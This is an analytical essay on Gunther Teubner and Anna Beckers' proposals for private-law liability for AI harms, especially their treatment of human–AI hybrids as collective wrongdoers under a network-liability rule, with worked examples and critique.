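# Teubner and Beckers on treating human–AI hybrids as collective legal actors

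## The liability gap and the three kinds of AI risk

Gunther Teubner is professor emeritus of private law and legal sociology at Goethe University Frankfurt, and Anna Beckers is professor of private law and social theory at Maastricht University. Private law covers contracts, injuries and damages between private parties. Since 2018, Teubner has argued, at first alone and then with Beckers, that AI systems cause harm in three different ways and that each calls for its own rule on who pays. Their most unusual proposal is for cases where people and an AI system work together so closely that nobody can say whose decision did the damage. They argue that the law should then treat the whole association of people and machine, which they call a hybrid, as the wrongdoer.

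Beckers and Teubner start from a problem in existing law, the liability gap. As they put it in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* ("Digital Actants, Hybrids, Swarms", 2024), nobody is liable when an autonomous algorithm makes a wrong decision and every person involved was careful, so the victim bears the loss.

### How careful people leave a victim without a claim

Under the ordinary rule of fault liability, a person pays for harm only if they breached a duty. If the programmer, the manufacturer and the operator all did what the law requires, the victim has nobody to sue. Courts can raise the standard of care, and the EU's AI Act imposes new duties on the makers and operators of AI systems, but Beckers and Teubner respond that the system can still go wrong even when people meet every duty, old or new.

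Vicarious liability makes one party liable for wrongs committed by another acting on its behalf, as an employer is liable for an employee's. Under section 278 of the German Civil Code, a party who uses a helper to perform a contract is liable for the helper's breaches, but on the prevailing view a program cannot be a helper because it has no legal capacity. So a firm that sends a human adviser is liable for the adviser's mistakes, while a firm that uses a program for the same job avoids liability if it can show that it deployed the program properly. Beckers and Teubner object that this treats like cases differently. This is probably their most persuasive argument, since it doesn't depend on a theory of what machines are.

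Strict liability requires someone to pay for harm even without proof that they were at fault. Legislatures apply it to activities that are dangerous but useful enough to permit, such as driving and flying, and in Germany only the legislature may add activities to the list. Many reformers want to add AI. Beckers and Teubner think this would go too far, because an operator would pay even when the program had done nothing unlawful. They also think it would not go far enough, because strict liability rules tend to exclude purely financial loss, so victims would usually recover only for bodily injury and property damage. Both objections depend on distinguishing the risk of mechanical failure, which the law addresses for locomotives, from the risk of wrong decisions, which it should address for autonomous programs.

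Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Beckers and Teubner deny that this liability is truly strict. They read it as mostly fault liability, because a manufacturer who proves that it met all its duties is not liable. If a court could instead treat a seriously wrong decision by a program as a defect in itself, the liability gap would be much smaller than they say, at least for the kinds of damage that product liability covers.

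The last concept is legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, as a company does. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, which would make them responsible for compensating the damage they caused. Beckers and Teubner reject the idea for now. Money set aside for such a robot would sit idle, and the people behind it could use it to avoid liability. Their main objection is that today's programs are used to pursue the interests of people and firms and have no business of their own. The Parliament later dropped the proposal, and in 2022 the German Jurists' Conference unanimously opposed it. Beckers and Teubner prefer partial legal personhood, under which an entity has legal capacity for certain purposes only. Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, describes it as a "halfway"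 status between object and person.

Beckers and Teubner argue that the gap matters because freeing firms from liability for the least controllable part of their activity subsidises that part, and because whoever delegates a decision should be responsible for it. Others, including the legal scholar Marietta Auer, reply that some losses are risks of life that the victim must bear.

Their case for the gap is mainly doctrinal. They set out eight scenarios but do not count uncompensated victims. Some scenarios concern technologies or their uses, such as big-data forecasts that go wrong for reasons nobody can identify, while others concern branches of law. The scenario on generative AI fits badly. Their example is a lawyer who filed a brief containing a court decision that the AI had invented, but filing citations without checking them is careless, and fault liability already covers carelessness.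 The contract cases are stronger, because there a careful operator can escape liability for a program's mistake.

### From machine behaviour to social expectations

Teubner and Beckers want a small number of liability rules, matched to typical risks. They argue that a single rule for every AI system would often make the wrong person pay, and that politics and lobbying would shape separate rules for lawnmowers, surgical robots and kitchen appliances. People hurt by a self-driving car might then benefit from strict liability while hospital patients had no protection from a faulty algorithm.

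For the types they draw on computer science. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, called for a new field that would study AI systems much as ethologists study animals, by observing what they do in their surroundings. They sorted such research into three "scales of inquiry":

- Individual machine behaviour covers what a particular program does, with attention to properties that stem from its code or design.
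- Collective machine behaviour covers what happens when machines interact with one another.
- Hybrid human-machine behaviour covers the interactions between machines and people.

These scales organise a research programme, and Beckers and Teubner define them more narrowly. Rahwan and colleagues use "hybrid" for almost any setting in which people and machines influence each other, including dating sites, news filters and care robots. Beckers and Teubner reserve it for cases where human and machine contributions to a decision are inseparable. The original scales also overlap. Driverless cars appear at the individual scale, for how they overtake, and at the collective scale, as fully autonomous transport systems. Researchers can study the same cars at both scales, but a judge has to choose one because the choice determines who is liable.

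Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, call Rahwan and colleagues' typology their starting point, but Teubner (2018) had already named three matching risks in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, a year before the typology was published. The typology therefore supports a scheme that Teubner had developed independently and that could stand without it.

Teubner and Beckers object to deriving liability directly from the technology, which they call a short circuit. Between machine and law they place socio-digital institutions, or "stabilized complexes of social expectations" about how algorithms behave in a given setting. An expectation becomes an institution in this sense once people can assume that others share it. They add this step because code alone does not settle what role a program plays. The German edition, for example, treats a generative AI program that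 writes texts to fulfil a firm's contract as the firm's helper, but treats a long exchange between a person and a chatbot as a hybrid. The technology may be identical, but people rely on it differently and different things can go wrong. Teubner and Beckers add that social expectations translate fairly easily into legal rules, since both take an if-then form.

This layer gives the social sciences a large part in the argument. In *Anna Beckers / Gunther Teubner, Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, a largely admiring review, the sociologist Ochs (2025) points out that Beckers and Teubner rely on two theories that disagree. They analyse swarms of algorithms with systems theory, which keeps technology and society strictly apart, but hybrids with actor-network theory, which denies that the two can be separated. Ochs thinks lawyers need not mind, because the resulting liability scheme is coherent.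 That seems fair as far as the rules go, but the conflict between the theories weakens any claim that the three types follow from one account of society.

### Three risks and three rules

The scheme that results looks like this:

| Machine behaviour | Socio-digital institution | Risk | Rule | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Digital assistance: a program carries out a task for someone | Autonomy risk: the program decides wrongly in a way nobody could foresee | Vicarious liability | The user or operator who delegated the task |
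| Hybrid | Human–algorithm association | Association risk: a joint decision does harm and nobody can separate the contributions | Network liability | The members of the hybrid |
| Collective | Digital interconnection: many programs react to one another | Interconnection risk: harm arises with no identifiable actor behind it | Industry fund | The firms in the sector |

Vicarious liability applies first, and only to autonomous programs. In a blog summary of his 2018 article, Teubner (2019) counts a program as legally autonomous if its task is to choose between alternatives, it must weigh several criteria to do so, and a programmer can neither predict nor explain the choice and can only correct it afterwards. Intelligence, feeling and self-awareness are irrelevant. If a person or firm delegates a task to such a program, and the program's conduct breaches a duty in contract or tort and causes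 the damage, the person or firm is liable as if a human assistant had done it. Unlike most strict liability rules, this one covers financial loss.

Beckers and Teubner apply it to a lawsuit over robo-advice (automated investment advice). Samathur Li, a Hong Kong tycoon, sued the investment broker Costa for $23 million. A supercomputer called K1 had combed online sources to gauge investors' mood and predict US stock futures. It did well in simulations but regularly lost money in real trading. On 14 February 2018, a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, cost Li more than $20 million. Beckers and Teubner describe the suit as the first known claim over investment losses from an autonomous algorithm's decisions.

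As Teubner and Beckers read current law, Li loses unless he can prove that Costa breached a duty as a broker. Under their rule, Li could also rely on a breach by K1, which would count against Costa if Costa had contracted to manage Li's portfolio and left the work to K1. K1 would need only enough legal capacity to perform Costa's duties and to breach them. Teubner and Beckers think courts could grant this capacity without waiting for a statute, as they have done for some human associations.

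The difficulty is the word "breach". Beckers and Teubner state that the stop-loss order was unlawful, but they do not name the duty it violated, and a losing trade is not by itself a breach of contract. A human broker who placed the same order might have owed Li nothing. So the rule removes one obstacle for Li, but he must still show what counts as proper conduct for trading software. Beckers and Teubner also dismiss strict liability a little too quickly in this case. They warn that it would lead to a flood of claims for financial loss, although by their own account strict rules usually exclude such loss. The warning applies only to a new statute broad enough to cover it.

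Some lawyers find it unfair that the user alone should pay when the manufacturer built the program and keeps updating it. Beckers and Teubner reply that each party should bear the risk it took on. The user chose to delegate and so answers for the delegation, while the manufacturer remains subject to product liability for design, production and monitoring.

Network liability applies where nobody can separate the human and machine parts of a decision. The law then attributes the wrong to the hybrid, and its members pay. If that fails too, because the harm came from programs reacting to one another without human involvement, Teubner and Beckers propose a compulsory fund instead of a search for a wrongdoer. Firms in the sector would pay into it in advance according to market share. After a large loss, the agency in charge could order the firms best able to solve the problem to undo the damage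 or prevent a repetition, if necessary by shutting a system down. The model is the US Superfund for environmental damage, which provides for clean-up as well as compensation.

Their example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index plunged as trading algorithms reacted to one another. US prosecutors pursued a single trader, Navinder Sarao, for "spoofing", placing false orders to induce other traders' programs to follow, then trading the opposite way. Beckers and Teubner accept that spoofing triggered the crash, but they attribute most of the damage to high-speed programs so similar that they reinforced each other's moves. They propose charging the users and producers of trading algorithms a small market access fee to compensate victims, and letting the financial supervisor order changes such as a built-in slowdown.

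The diagnosis is plausible, and Rahwan and colleagues also list flash crashes among the unintended effects of interacting algorithms. The remedy fits the case less well. To keep ordinary market swings out of the fund, Beckers and Teubner admit only losses from a breach of law by the networked algorithms. Yet they introduce the crash as a type of case in which each algorithm, on its own, behaves correctly. The clearest breach of law in 2010 was committed by Sarao, an identifiable human. A crash without a spoofer would test the fund better, because Beckers and Teubner would have to say which rule a group of individually lawful programs had broken.

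### From the 2018 article to the 2024 edition

The threefold scheme predates Teubner's collaboration with Beckers. Teubner published his article in September 2018 in the *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis*, a German private-law journal, and a version with a bilingual abstract appeared the same year in *Ancilla Iuris*. The article already matched each risk with a legal status for the program: an agent with limited legal capacity, a member of a human–machine association, or part of a risk pool. In *Digital Personhood?*, an English summary, Teubner suggested that the association itself could become the party to a contract. He was more tentative in a 2019 summary, where he called the association risk much less certain ground and a legal construct for it an untried alternative. Neither summary mentions an industry fund or a way of dividing damages among an association's members.

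Those rules came from Teubner's work with Beckers. Their joint book, *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence*, is dated January 2022, though they cite it as a 2021 work. It uses "enterprise liability" for what they now call network liability, and "crowds" for what they now call swarms. Two English articles followed in 2023. *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* condenses the whole scheme, while *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?*, in the *Journal of Law and Society*, covers only hybrids and whether one can attribute actions to them as collective actors. Their German article, *Mensch-Algorithmus-Hybride als Quasi-Organisationen?*, makes the same case.

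The 2024 German edition is a heavily revised translation of the book. Its main addition is generative AI, which it includes in the list of liability gaps, with ChatGPT as a new test case alongside robo-advice, computer-assisted journalism, the flash crash and Google's autocomplete. Digital assistance still gets the most space, about a hundred pages compared with about forty for hybrids. But Beckers and Teubner now write that the difficulty of telling human from machine contributions arises especially in repeated exchanges with generative AI. If they are right, hybrids now occur in ordinary office work, not only in specialised settings such as data journalism.

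## Why the authors call the hybrid an actor

Beckers and Teubner could have defended network liability as a practical rule for cases with poor evidence. They claim more than that: a hybrid acts, much as a company does, so the law is right to treat it as the wrongdoer. Their argument has four steps:

1. In some joint decisions, nobody can separate what the people contributed from what the algorithm contributed.
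2. Such a decision can have properties that no member's own conduct has. In particular, it can be unlawful although every member behaved correctly.
3. People already attribute decisions of this kind to organisations. They say that a bank refused a loan, and they mean the bank as a whole.
4. The law can therefore attribute the decision to the hybrid, as it attributes decisions to companies.

Many economists would object that only individuals act. They see a company as a "nexus of contracts", a bundle of agreements between people, and think that calling it a person is at best shorthand. Beckers and Teubner reply that this view leaves out the social relations that sociologists study. The dispute matters less in court than in theory, since lawyers who share the economists' view still accept that victims can sue companies.

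### When nobody can trace a decision

If two hunters fire carelessly at the same moment and one pellet injures a bystander, one of them fired it, even if there isn't enough evidence to tell which. In Summers v. Tice (1948), the Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable in such a case without treating them as a collective actor.

Beckers and Teubner argue that because nobody can identify an individual actor, one can attribute the wrongful act only to the association. This doesn't follow, because a court could also attribute the decision to whoever chose to use the program, or leave the loss with the victim, as they think current law does. In *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?* they reverse the argument and say that individual accountability fails when the association "comes to be viewed as a collective actor". In the German companion article, they likewise trace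 the failure to the need to focus on the association itself as the unit of action. But they can't use the failure of individual accountability to prove that a collective actor exists if they also use the collective actor to explain that failure.

Their better argument is that no "linear connection" leads from the members' interactions to the collective that emerges from them. A natural reading is that each human input responds to the program's last output and shapes the next one, so even a perfect record would not let anyone divide the result into separate shares.

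Chatbots are an awkward example of human and machine contributions that can't be separated, because a conversation usually leaves a transcript showing who wrote each sentence and often where an error came in. If the chatbot invented a figure in its third answer and the user relied on it, the contributions are easy to separate. Perhaps nobody can explain why the program invented the figure, but that is the autonomy risk, for which Beckers and Teubner already propose vicarious liability.

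The argument is stronger when a full record exists and still doesn't show that any one party was at fault. Suppose a clerk asks a program for all customers with overdue accounts. The program includes customers whose payments are in transit, which is one ordinary meaning of "overdue". The clerk reasonably takes the list to mean customers in default and reports them to a credit agency, and some of them then fail to get a mortgage. The harm came from the combination, and more evidence would not show it to be one party's mistake. Yet the liability rule that Beckers and Teubner propose might exclude this case, because it requires that nobody can establish causal links between the individual actions and the damage, and here the links are clear.

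### Groups that do wrong when no member does

Beckers and Teubner cite the philosophers Philip Pettit (2007) and David Copp (2007) for the idea that a group can do wrong even if no member does. Copp defends what he calls collective moral autonomy, the view that a group can have a duty, or deserve blame, even if no member has that duty or deserves that blame. Pettit argues that organised groups can be responsible in their own right, and that if we refuse to hold them responsible, nobody will answer for some wrongs.

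A voting puzzle, of a kind that Pettit has often used, shows how a group's decision can come apart from its members' views. A bank committee has to grant a loan if the applicant's income is high enough and the house is good security. Its three members judge as follows:

| | Is the income high enough? | Is the house good security? | Should the bank lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
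| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two conditions separately, it finds that both hold and grants the loan, although two of its three members think it should refuse. The decision depends on the committee's procedure and cannot be inferred from the members' opinions about lending.

The result would be the same if a credit-scoring program took member C's place, so the puzzle doesn't require every member to be human. Beckers and Teubner remark briefly that Pettit's argument is relevant to algorithmic action too. But the committee is a poor model for a hybrid in one respect, because everyone can see how each member voted. The group's decision differs from the members' views even though their contributions are fully separable. To be an agent, a group needs a procedure for turning its members' judgements into decisions,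 and it has to keep to that procedure over time. The members' contributions don't have to be inseparable. Pettit also requires that a responsible group be able to judge its options as right or wrong and act on that judgement. A company with a board and a compliance department may be able to do this, but a person and a program that work together for an afternoon have little procedure beyond the person's decision to stop.

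Private law requires less than moral philosophy does, because a court in a negligence case measures conduct against an objective standard and does not look for a guilty mind. This makes the extension to hybrids easier, but it also makes Pettit and Copp's arguments more an analogy for the liability rule than a foundation for it.

### A chain of messages and a pool of capacities

Teubner takes his account of collective actors mainly from Niklas Luhmann, the German sociologist who described society as made up of communications rather than people. As Teubner explained in 2019, a collective actor in this tradition is a chain of messages. To become an actor, the chain must include messages about itself, which together form a self-description, and people must attribute events in the chain to that self-description as its actions.

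A company meets both conditions. Its minutes, contracts and accounts refer to "the company", and customers and courts treat an order signed by an employee as the company's order. The company would remain the same actor even if every employee left over the years.

This account makes it easier to admit a machine as a member. If organisations consist of messages, a participant does not need a mind, as long as people can take its output as a message, understand it and respond. People who question a program and use its answers do this routinely. In *My Numerous Detours*, an essay on his academic career, Teubner (2024) grants that algorithms "remain mindless machines", but he thinks they become members of society once people firmly attribute actions to them.

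Teubner also draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour to explain the mixture of people and machines. Latour's actor-network theory counts anything that makes a difference to what others do as an "actant". When people and actants associate, they pool their capacities. Latour's best-known example is a person with a gun, a combination that differs from either alone. In Teubner's version, software has a limited capacity to act but cannot communicate, so people supply that ability.

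The gun example also shows that pooling capacities is not enough to make a hybrid an actor, since people do this with every useful tool. A driver and a car pool their capacities, and courts readily hold the driver liable. The legal scholar Malte Gruber, in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects*, likewise describes ensembles of people and things as actors, but writes that their artificial components can only sometimes appear as driving forces and independent agents. Identifying those cases requires a criterion, and Luhmann's two conditions are the best candidates.

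In 2019 Teubner wrote that a hybrid association of people and machines, like a formal organisation, develops an internal perspective, a perception of itself and its own ranking of preferences. He added that it has its own social needs and political interests. In his view, none of these can be reduced to the people or algorithms involved, who act "for" the hybrid and not for themselves.

It is hard to find any of this in a person working with a chatbot. If a consultant spends several weeks drafting a report with one, the work may well lead to a conclusion that neither would have reached alone, so it may have emergent properties in a modest sense. But a ranking of preferences has to guide later choices, and the consultant can overrule any suggestion, start a new conversation or switch to another program. Both of Luhmann's conditions fail, because the pair has no name and produces no description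 of itself, and the client treats the report as the consultant's. A chatbot with a memory of earlier projects would give the pair something like a shared history, but it would hardly give them political interests.

A team that has worked with one system for years comes closer to being a collective actor. It has routines and a division of tasks, and other people may speak of what the team decided. But such teams usually belong to a company, which is already a legal person that victims can sue. Calling the team a hybrid then matters mainly because the hybrid includes parties outside the company, such as the firm that made the software.

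By 2023 Beckers and Teubner had a more cautious description. In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* they place contacts between people and algorithms on a scale from brief interactions through loose networks to collective associations. Collective associations have an internal division of labour, pooled resources and a distribution of competences. These features would be a sensible threshold, but they are not among the conditions of the liability rule, which requires dense cooperation and a decision that nobody can attribute to either side. A court could therefore apply the rule to the consultant's report without asking whether an association existed.

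In *My Numerous Detours*, Teubner distinguishes two kinds of emergence. Existing elements can interact to produce new properties, or, in the more demanding case, a new social system can arise and produce its own basic operations. He draws the distinction for transnational law, where a social norm becomes law once a tribunal uses it to decide what is legal. When this distinction is applied to hybrids, the clerk's mistaken list is an example of new properties. A collective actor in Luhmann's sense requires a new system, and an unexpected result is not enough to establish one.

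There is also little evidence that people attribute decisions to hybrids. When staff and software jointly get something wrong, people seem more likely to blame the firm, the employee or "the algorithm". This gap is serious because the authors want liability to follow settled social expectations. Teubner is inconsistent about whether the law may recognise actors before society does. He writes that private law will have to invent new collective subjects "by its own authority", even where no such social actors have existed before, but he also wants it to build on self-organisation that has already begun. Lawmakers who can invent actors do not need the sociological argument, but if they have to follow society, the case for hybrids is still weak.

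### How far hybrids resemble partnerships and corporations

The German edition includes a section on the "organisation analogy". The comparison comes out differently for the two main kinds of business organisation:

| | Corporation | German civil-law partnership | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it begins | Registration | Agreement on a common purpose, which can be tacit | Dense cooperation |
| Assets | Its own | Its own | None |
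| Who acts for it | Organs such as a board | The partners | Nobody has this role |
| Who is liable for its wrongs | The corporation | The partnership and the partners | The members |

Partnerships are the closer match. In German law a civil-law partnership can arise without registration, sometimes before the partners realise they have founded one. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice held that such a partnership can have rights and duties of its own if it deals with outsiders. The legislature added this rule to the Civil Code only in a reform that took effect in 2024. So the hybrid's lack of registration is no great obstacle, and German judges have recognised a new bearer of rights before without a statute.

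Even a tacit partnership rests on a common purpose. A software producer's purpose is to sell software to thousands of customers it has never met, whatever they do with it, and the program cannot agree to anything. Beckers and Teubner avoid this problem by relying on actual cooperation instead of consent, but they give up the usual reason for making partners answer for one another, which is that the partners chose to join.

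A hybrid also has no assets, so a judgement against it alone would be worthless. Beckers and Teubner accept this and therefore direct liability to the members. They offer less of an answer to the hybrid's lack of organs, which means that nobody is authorised to receive or settle a claim on its behalf, or to change how it works after an accident.

The lack of organs also weakens the comparison with corporations on the central point. Under section 31 of the German Civil Code, which courts also apply to companies, an association is liable for wrongs that its board members and other representatives commit in their role. A court normally starts with a person's wrongful conduct and attributes it to the organisation. Courts have loosened this by treating poor organisation as a wrong in itself, but even then somebody failed to organise properly. Beckers and Teubner want to attribute a wrong to the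 hybrid when no identifiable person behaved wrongly. Company law is a good precedent for treating a group as an actor, but a much weaker one for finding a wrong that no individual committed.

### From contracting party to legal person

Teubner first developed the idea for both contracts and damage. Under the ordinary law of agency, an agent makes a declaration on behalf of a principal, who becomes the party to the contract, so a court must keep the two apart. Suppose a program proposes prices for a supply contract, an employee changes the delivery dates, and the program then rewrites the terms. If the association itself were the contracting party, as Teubner suggested in 2018, a court would treat all this as one declaration, without having to work out, "painstakingly and often arbitrarily", who contributed what.

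A business partner mainly wants to know who will deliver and who will pay, and an association without assets can do neither. Treating the company that employs the human as the contracting party would usually give the partner what it needs.

In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner distinguish three legal forms for a hybrid:

- **The association as a legal person.** The law would attribute actions, rights, duties and liability to the association itself. Beckers and Teubner say that this would break completely new ground.
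- **Contractual purpose.** Courts would use the purpose of the contract to interpret what the computer declared and to work out the participants' rights and duties. This is possible under current law and creates no new actor.
- **The algorithm as a network node.** By analogy with network liability, the law would treat the algorithm as one point in a network of participants.

Teubner and Beckers favour the network form. A network in Teubner's sense, such as a franchise, links independent parties without merging them into one company, which suits producers and users better than a corporation would. The network form also separates who acted from who pays, two questions that full legal personhood ties together, so the hybrid can count as the wrongdoer without owning anything.

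Teubner and Beckers moved towards full personhood for hybrids over time, at least as a plan for future law. In 2018 Teubner called membership in a human–machine association "a possible answer" to the association risk. In a longer article that year, he argued for a carefully calibrated status and rejected the simple, complete personification of human–computer associations. Beckers and Teubner still posed full personhood as a question in a chapter heading of their 2021 book, and in 2023 they wrote only that it "could even be" a solution for the future. In the 2024 German edition, they present hybrids as full legal subjects under the heading "our proposal" for future law, and then propose network liability for the law as it stands.

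The change does not affect what they want courts to do now. In *My Numerous Detours*, also from 2024, Teubner calls it premature to make algorithms full legal persons but argues that private law should personify human–algorithm associations, especially for liability. The two positions are compatible if, for now, a hybrid gets only the limited status it needs to count as the wrongdoer.

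## How network liability would work

In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner reduce the rule to ten points, six conditions and four consequences. It applies only if vicarious liability does not, so a court first asks whether someone delegated a task to a program that then breached a duty. If nobody did, the victim can rely on network liability under these conditions:

1. People and machines cooperated.
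2. Their cooperation produced an unlawful decision.
3. Their activities were densely intertwined.
4. As a result, nobody can attribute the decision to either the human or the algorithm.
5. Nobody can establish causal links between the individual actions and the damage.
6. There is proof that the collective decision caused the damage.

If all six conditions hold, the software's producers, programmers and traders are liable, along with the human members of the hybrid. The claim is mainly against the producer, "the hub of the networked enterprise". The producer can then recover money from the others according to their network shares, which depend on how much each member benefits from and controls the hybrid.

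### What the victim still has to prove

Under this rule, the victim does not have to find out who made the mistake, but must still show that the decision was unlawful and caused the damage.

The fourth and fifth conditions are harder to handle because they are negative and the list does not specify who must prove them. A victim has normally never seen the prompts, drafts and logs, which the defendants hold, and can hardly prove that these records would not reveal the culprit. A sensible court would presume that the contributions are inseparable once the victim has shown close cooperation, and let the defendants prove otherwise. A producer might then escape liability by showing that an employee of the user made the mistake, but the victim would learn from the same evidence whom to sue instead.

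Beckers and Teubner also don't specify in the list which losses the rule covers. They extend vicarious liability to financial loss but include no similar point here. They must intend the same coverage, though, since their main example is a false accusation in the press.

### Attributing the wrong, then dividing the bill

Beckers and Teubner separate two steps that courts usually take together. The court first attributes the wrongful act to the hybrid as a collective actor, so it need not identify what each person and program contributed. It then passes liability to the members, because the hybrid has no assets. Beckers and Teubner justify the second step by pointing out that the members built the network, profit from it and control it, even if only indirectly.

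Teubner and Beckers name three models for the rule but do not explain them in detail. The first, American enterprise liability, can mean the idea that a business should bear the cost of the accidents it typically causes. It can also mean a narrower doctrine that treats several firms as one enterprise. In Hall v. Du Pont (1972), blasting caps had injured children in separate accidents, and the families could not tell which company had made each cap. A federal court in New York let them proceed against the industry's trade association and six manufacturers, which made up nearly the whole American industry. The families argued that the firms had jointly controlled the risk by following common safety practices.

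Market-share liability comes from lawsuits over DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later, when it was often impossible to tell which of the many manufacturers had supplied the pills. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the Supreme Court of California held that each manufacturer the victim had sued should pay in proportion to its share of the market, unless it could show that it had not made the pills.

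The German model, *Gesamthandshaftung*, takes its name from the "joint hand" in which partners traditionally held their partnership's property, and creditors could claim against that property. Under the modern law of civil-law partnerships, each partner is also personally liable for all of the partnership's debts, and a partner who pays can recover from the others.

In a review of *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence*, the legal scholar Tomàs Gabriel García-Micó places network liability between market-share liability and liability based on an organisation. That is a fair description, but the two models conflict on how much each defendant owes the victim. A DES manufacturer owes only its own share, as the California court confirmed in 1988, while a partner in a German partnership owes the full amount.

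The DES analogy is also weaker than the term "network share" suggests. If a company sold a fifth of the pills and pays a fifth of the damages in every case, its total payments will roughly match the harm its pills caused. Market share can therefore substitute for missing evidence about causation in a way that a member's benefit from a hybrid, or control over it, cannot. Benefit and control may be fair grounds for making a member pay, but the DES cases do not show that they are.

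### A false accusation with no careless author

The main example is a fictitious case that Beckers and Teubner base on reporting about the Panama Papers, the documents about offshore companies that leaked from a Panamanian law firm in 2016. An international group of journalists investigates illegal tax practices with software that marks, categorises and selects documents. The journalists work closely with the software throughout and check its results against what they know. They then accuse people or companies who had nothing to do with the scheme.

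The software worked as programmed, and the journalists met their duty to monitor it. Beckers and Teubner do not describe how the error arose, but suppose the software groups documents by name and city, as it should, and two businessmen in the same city share a name. The reporters check the group against a company register that lists only one of the men. Although each step is reasonable, the reporters end up accusing the wrong man.

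Vicarious liability fails here because the program breached no duty. Beckers and Teubner therefore attribute the wrongful conduct to the journalists and algorithms as a collective. The victim can sue a central member of the network, whether or not the law separately makes news providers or platforms strictly liable.

The case does not fit the conditions neatly. The journalists plainly harmed the victim by publishing the accusation, so there is a causal link between an individual action and the damage. The fifth condition makes sense only if it refers to *wrongful* individual actions. Read that way, the rule would also cover the clerk who misunderstood a program's list of overdue accounts, which would make it more useful than its wording suggests.

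The requirement that the decision be unlawful causes more trouble. In German law, journalists who have carefully researched a matter of public interest can often lawfully report a suspicion, even if it later proves false. If a court judged the hybrid by this standard, the careful work that protects the journalists would probably protect the hybrid too, and the victim would get nothing. If it applied a stricter standard, a newspaper could be liable for an error that would have been lawful had its staff read the documents without software. Beckers and Teubner need a standard of care for the combination, such as a duty to check identities in a way that would not be required of either the reporters or the software alone. Without one, courts might treat a decision as unlawful mainly because it proved wrong, which would bring the rule close to the strict liability they reject.

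### Dividing a million euros

Beckers and Teubner give no figures for the case, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the damages are €1,000,000 and the court finds that benefit and control are distributed as in the first two rows:

| | News organisation | Software producer | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic benefit | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Control | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Network share if both count equally | 40% (€400,000) | 45% (€450,000) | 15% (€150,000) |
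| Network share if benefit counts for three quarters | 50% (€500,000) | 37.5% (€375,000) | 12.5% (€125,000) |

With equal weights, each share is the average of the two percentages, so the news organisation's 60% and 20% give it a 40% share. The producer pays the victim the full €1 million and recovers €550,000 from the others. If benefit counts for three quarters of the weight, the producer recovers €625,000.

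The article gives no weights for control and benefit. The news organisation would bear €200,000 if only control counted and €600,000 if only benefit counted. It is also unclear whether a court should average the two criteria at all. It could multiply them instead, on the view that a member should pay most when it both profits from the hybrid and controls it. The producer's share would then rise to about 56%, and the journalists' would fall to about 6%.

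Courts would also have to decide what counts as benefit and control. The producer's benefit might be the licence fee for this investigation or some part of the value of its whole business. The news organisation seems to have a lot of control because it decides what to publish, but the producer decides how the software sorts documents and can change that with an update. The first step spares the court from separating the members' contributions to the decision, but the second requires it to compare their positions in the network, which could be nearly as difficult.

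The journalists' share is the hardest to defend, because they did nothing wrong yet owe €150,000 between them. Those with permanent jobs could probably pass much of the bill to their employer, because German labour courts limit what employees have to pay for harm they cause at work. Freelancers might not have that protection. The German edition may be more lenient. Ochs lists the members who have to contribute as the technology's operators, owners, manufacturers and suppliers, without mentioning the people who work with it. If the journalists did not have to contribute and the other equal-weight shares stayed in proportion, the news organisation would pay about €471,000 and the producer about €529,000.

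### Whom the victim can sue

In a single article, Beckers and Teubner give several accounts of who is liable. When they introduce network liability, they write that every member is liable according to its share, unless one company centrally coordinates the network through contracts. That company, usually the producer, then pays first. In the ten points, the producer pays first as a general rule. In the journalism case, the victim can sue either the producer or the news organisation that controls the investigation.

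García-Micó's review of *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* gives another version, in which the court holds liable the business that has control and benefits most, usually the manufacturer. In the illustration, no business meets both conditions, because the producer has the most control and the news organisation benefits most.

According to Ochs, the German edition lets the victim turn to any member as a "one-stop shop". That member pays the whole sum and then recovers from the others. The 2021 book already included a "One-Stop-Shop" approach, according to the contents listed by the bookseller Schweitzer Online. The German edition has separate headings for the external concentration of liability and its internal distribution. The most coherent reading is that the members' shares of liability affect only what they owe one another.

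Letting the victim choose whom to sue has practical advantages. A software producer may be based abroad, while the news organisation is easy to find and sue. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the producer may have no contract with the user and no way to correct the program afterwards, so it is hardly a hub. But the victim could also choose a freelance reporter, who would then owe a million euros and have to pursue two companies to recover most of it. A court could avoid this by limiting the choice to the businesses in the network.

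The choice of defendant matters most if a member is insolvent, a problem for which the article has no rule. Suppose the producer in the illustration cannot pay anything, the other members can, and both criteria count equally:

| Who owes what to the victim | What the victim receives |
|---|---|
| Each member owes only its share | €550,000 |
| Only the producer is liable to the victim | Nothing |
| Any member owes the full amount | €1,000,000 |

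Only the last rule closes the liability gap in this case, by making the members share the missing €450,000. Under section 426 of the German Civil Code, when people jointly owe a debt and one of them cannot contribute, the others by default make up the shortfall. If they did so in proportion to their shares, the news organisation would pay about €727,000 and the journalists about €273,000. The market-share model would leave the loss with the victim. The partnership model therefore better suits a proposal meant to protect victims, but it makes careful people pay for someone else's insolvency as well as for a wrong that none of them committed.

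### When cooperation is dense enough

Network liability falls between vicarious liability and the industry fund. Beckers and Teubner distinguish it from the fund by whether people and algorithms communicated in both directions, so a human who merely triggers a chain of automated reactions does not make that chain a hybrid.

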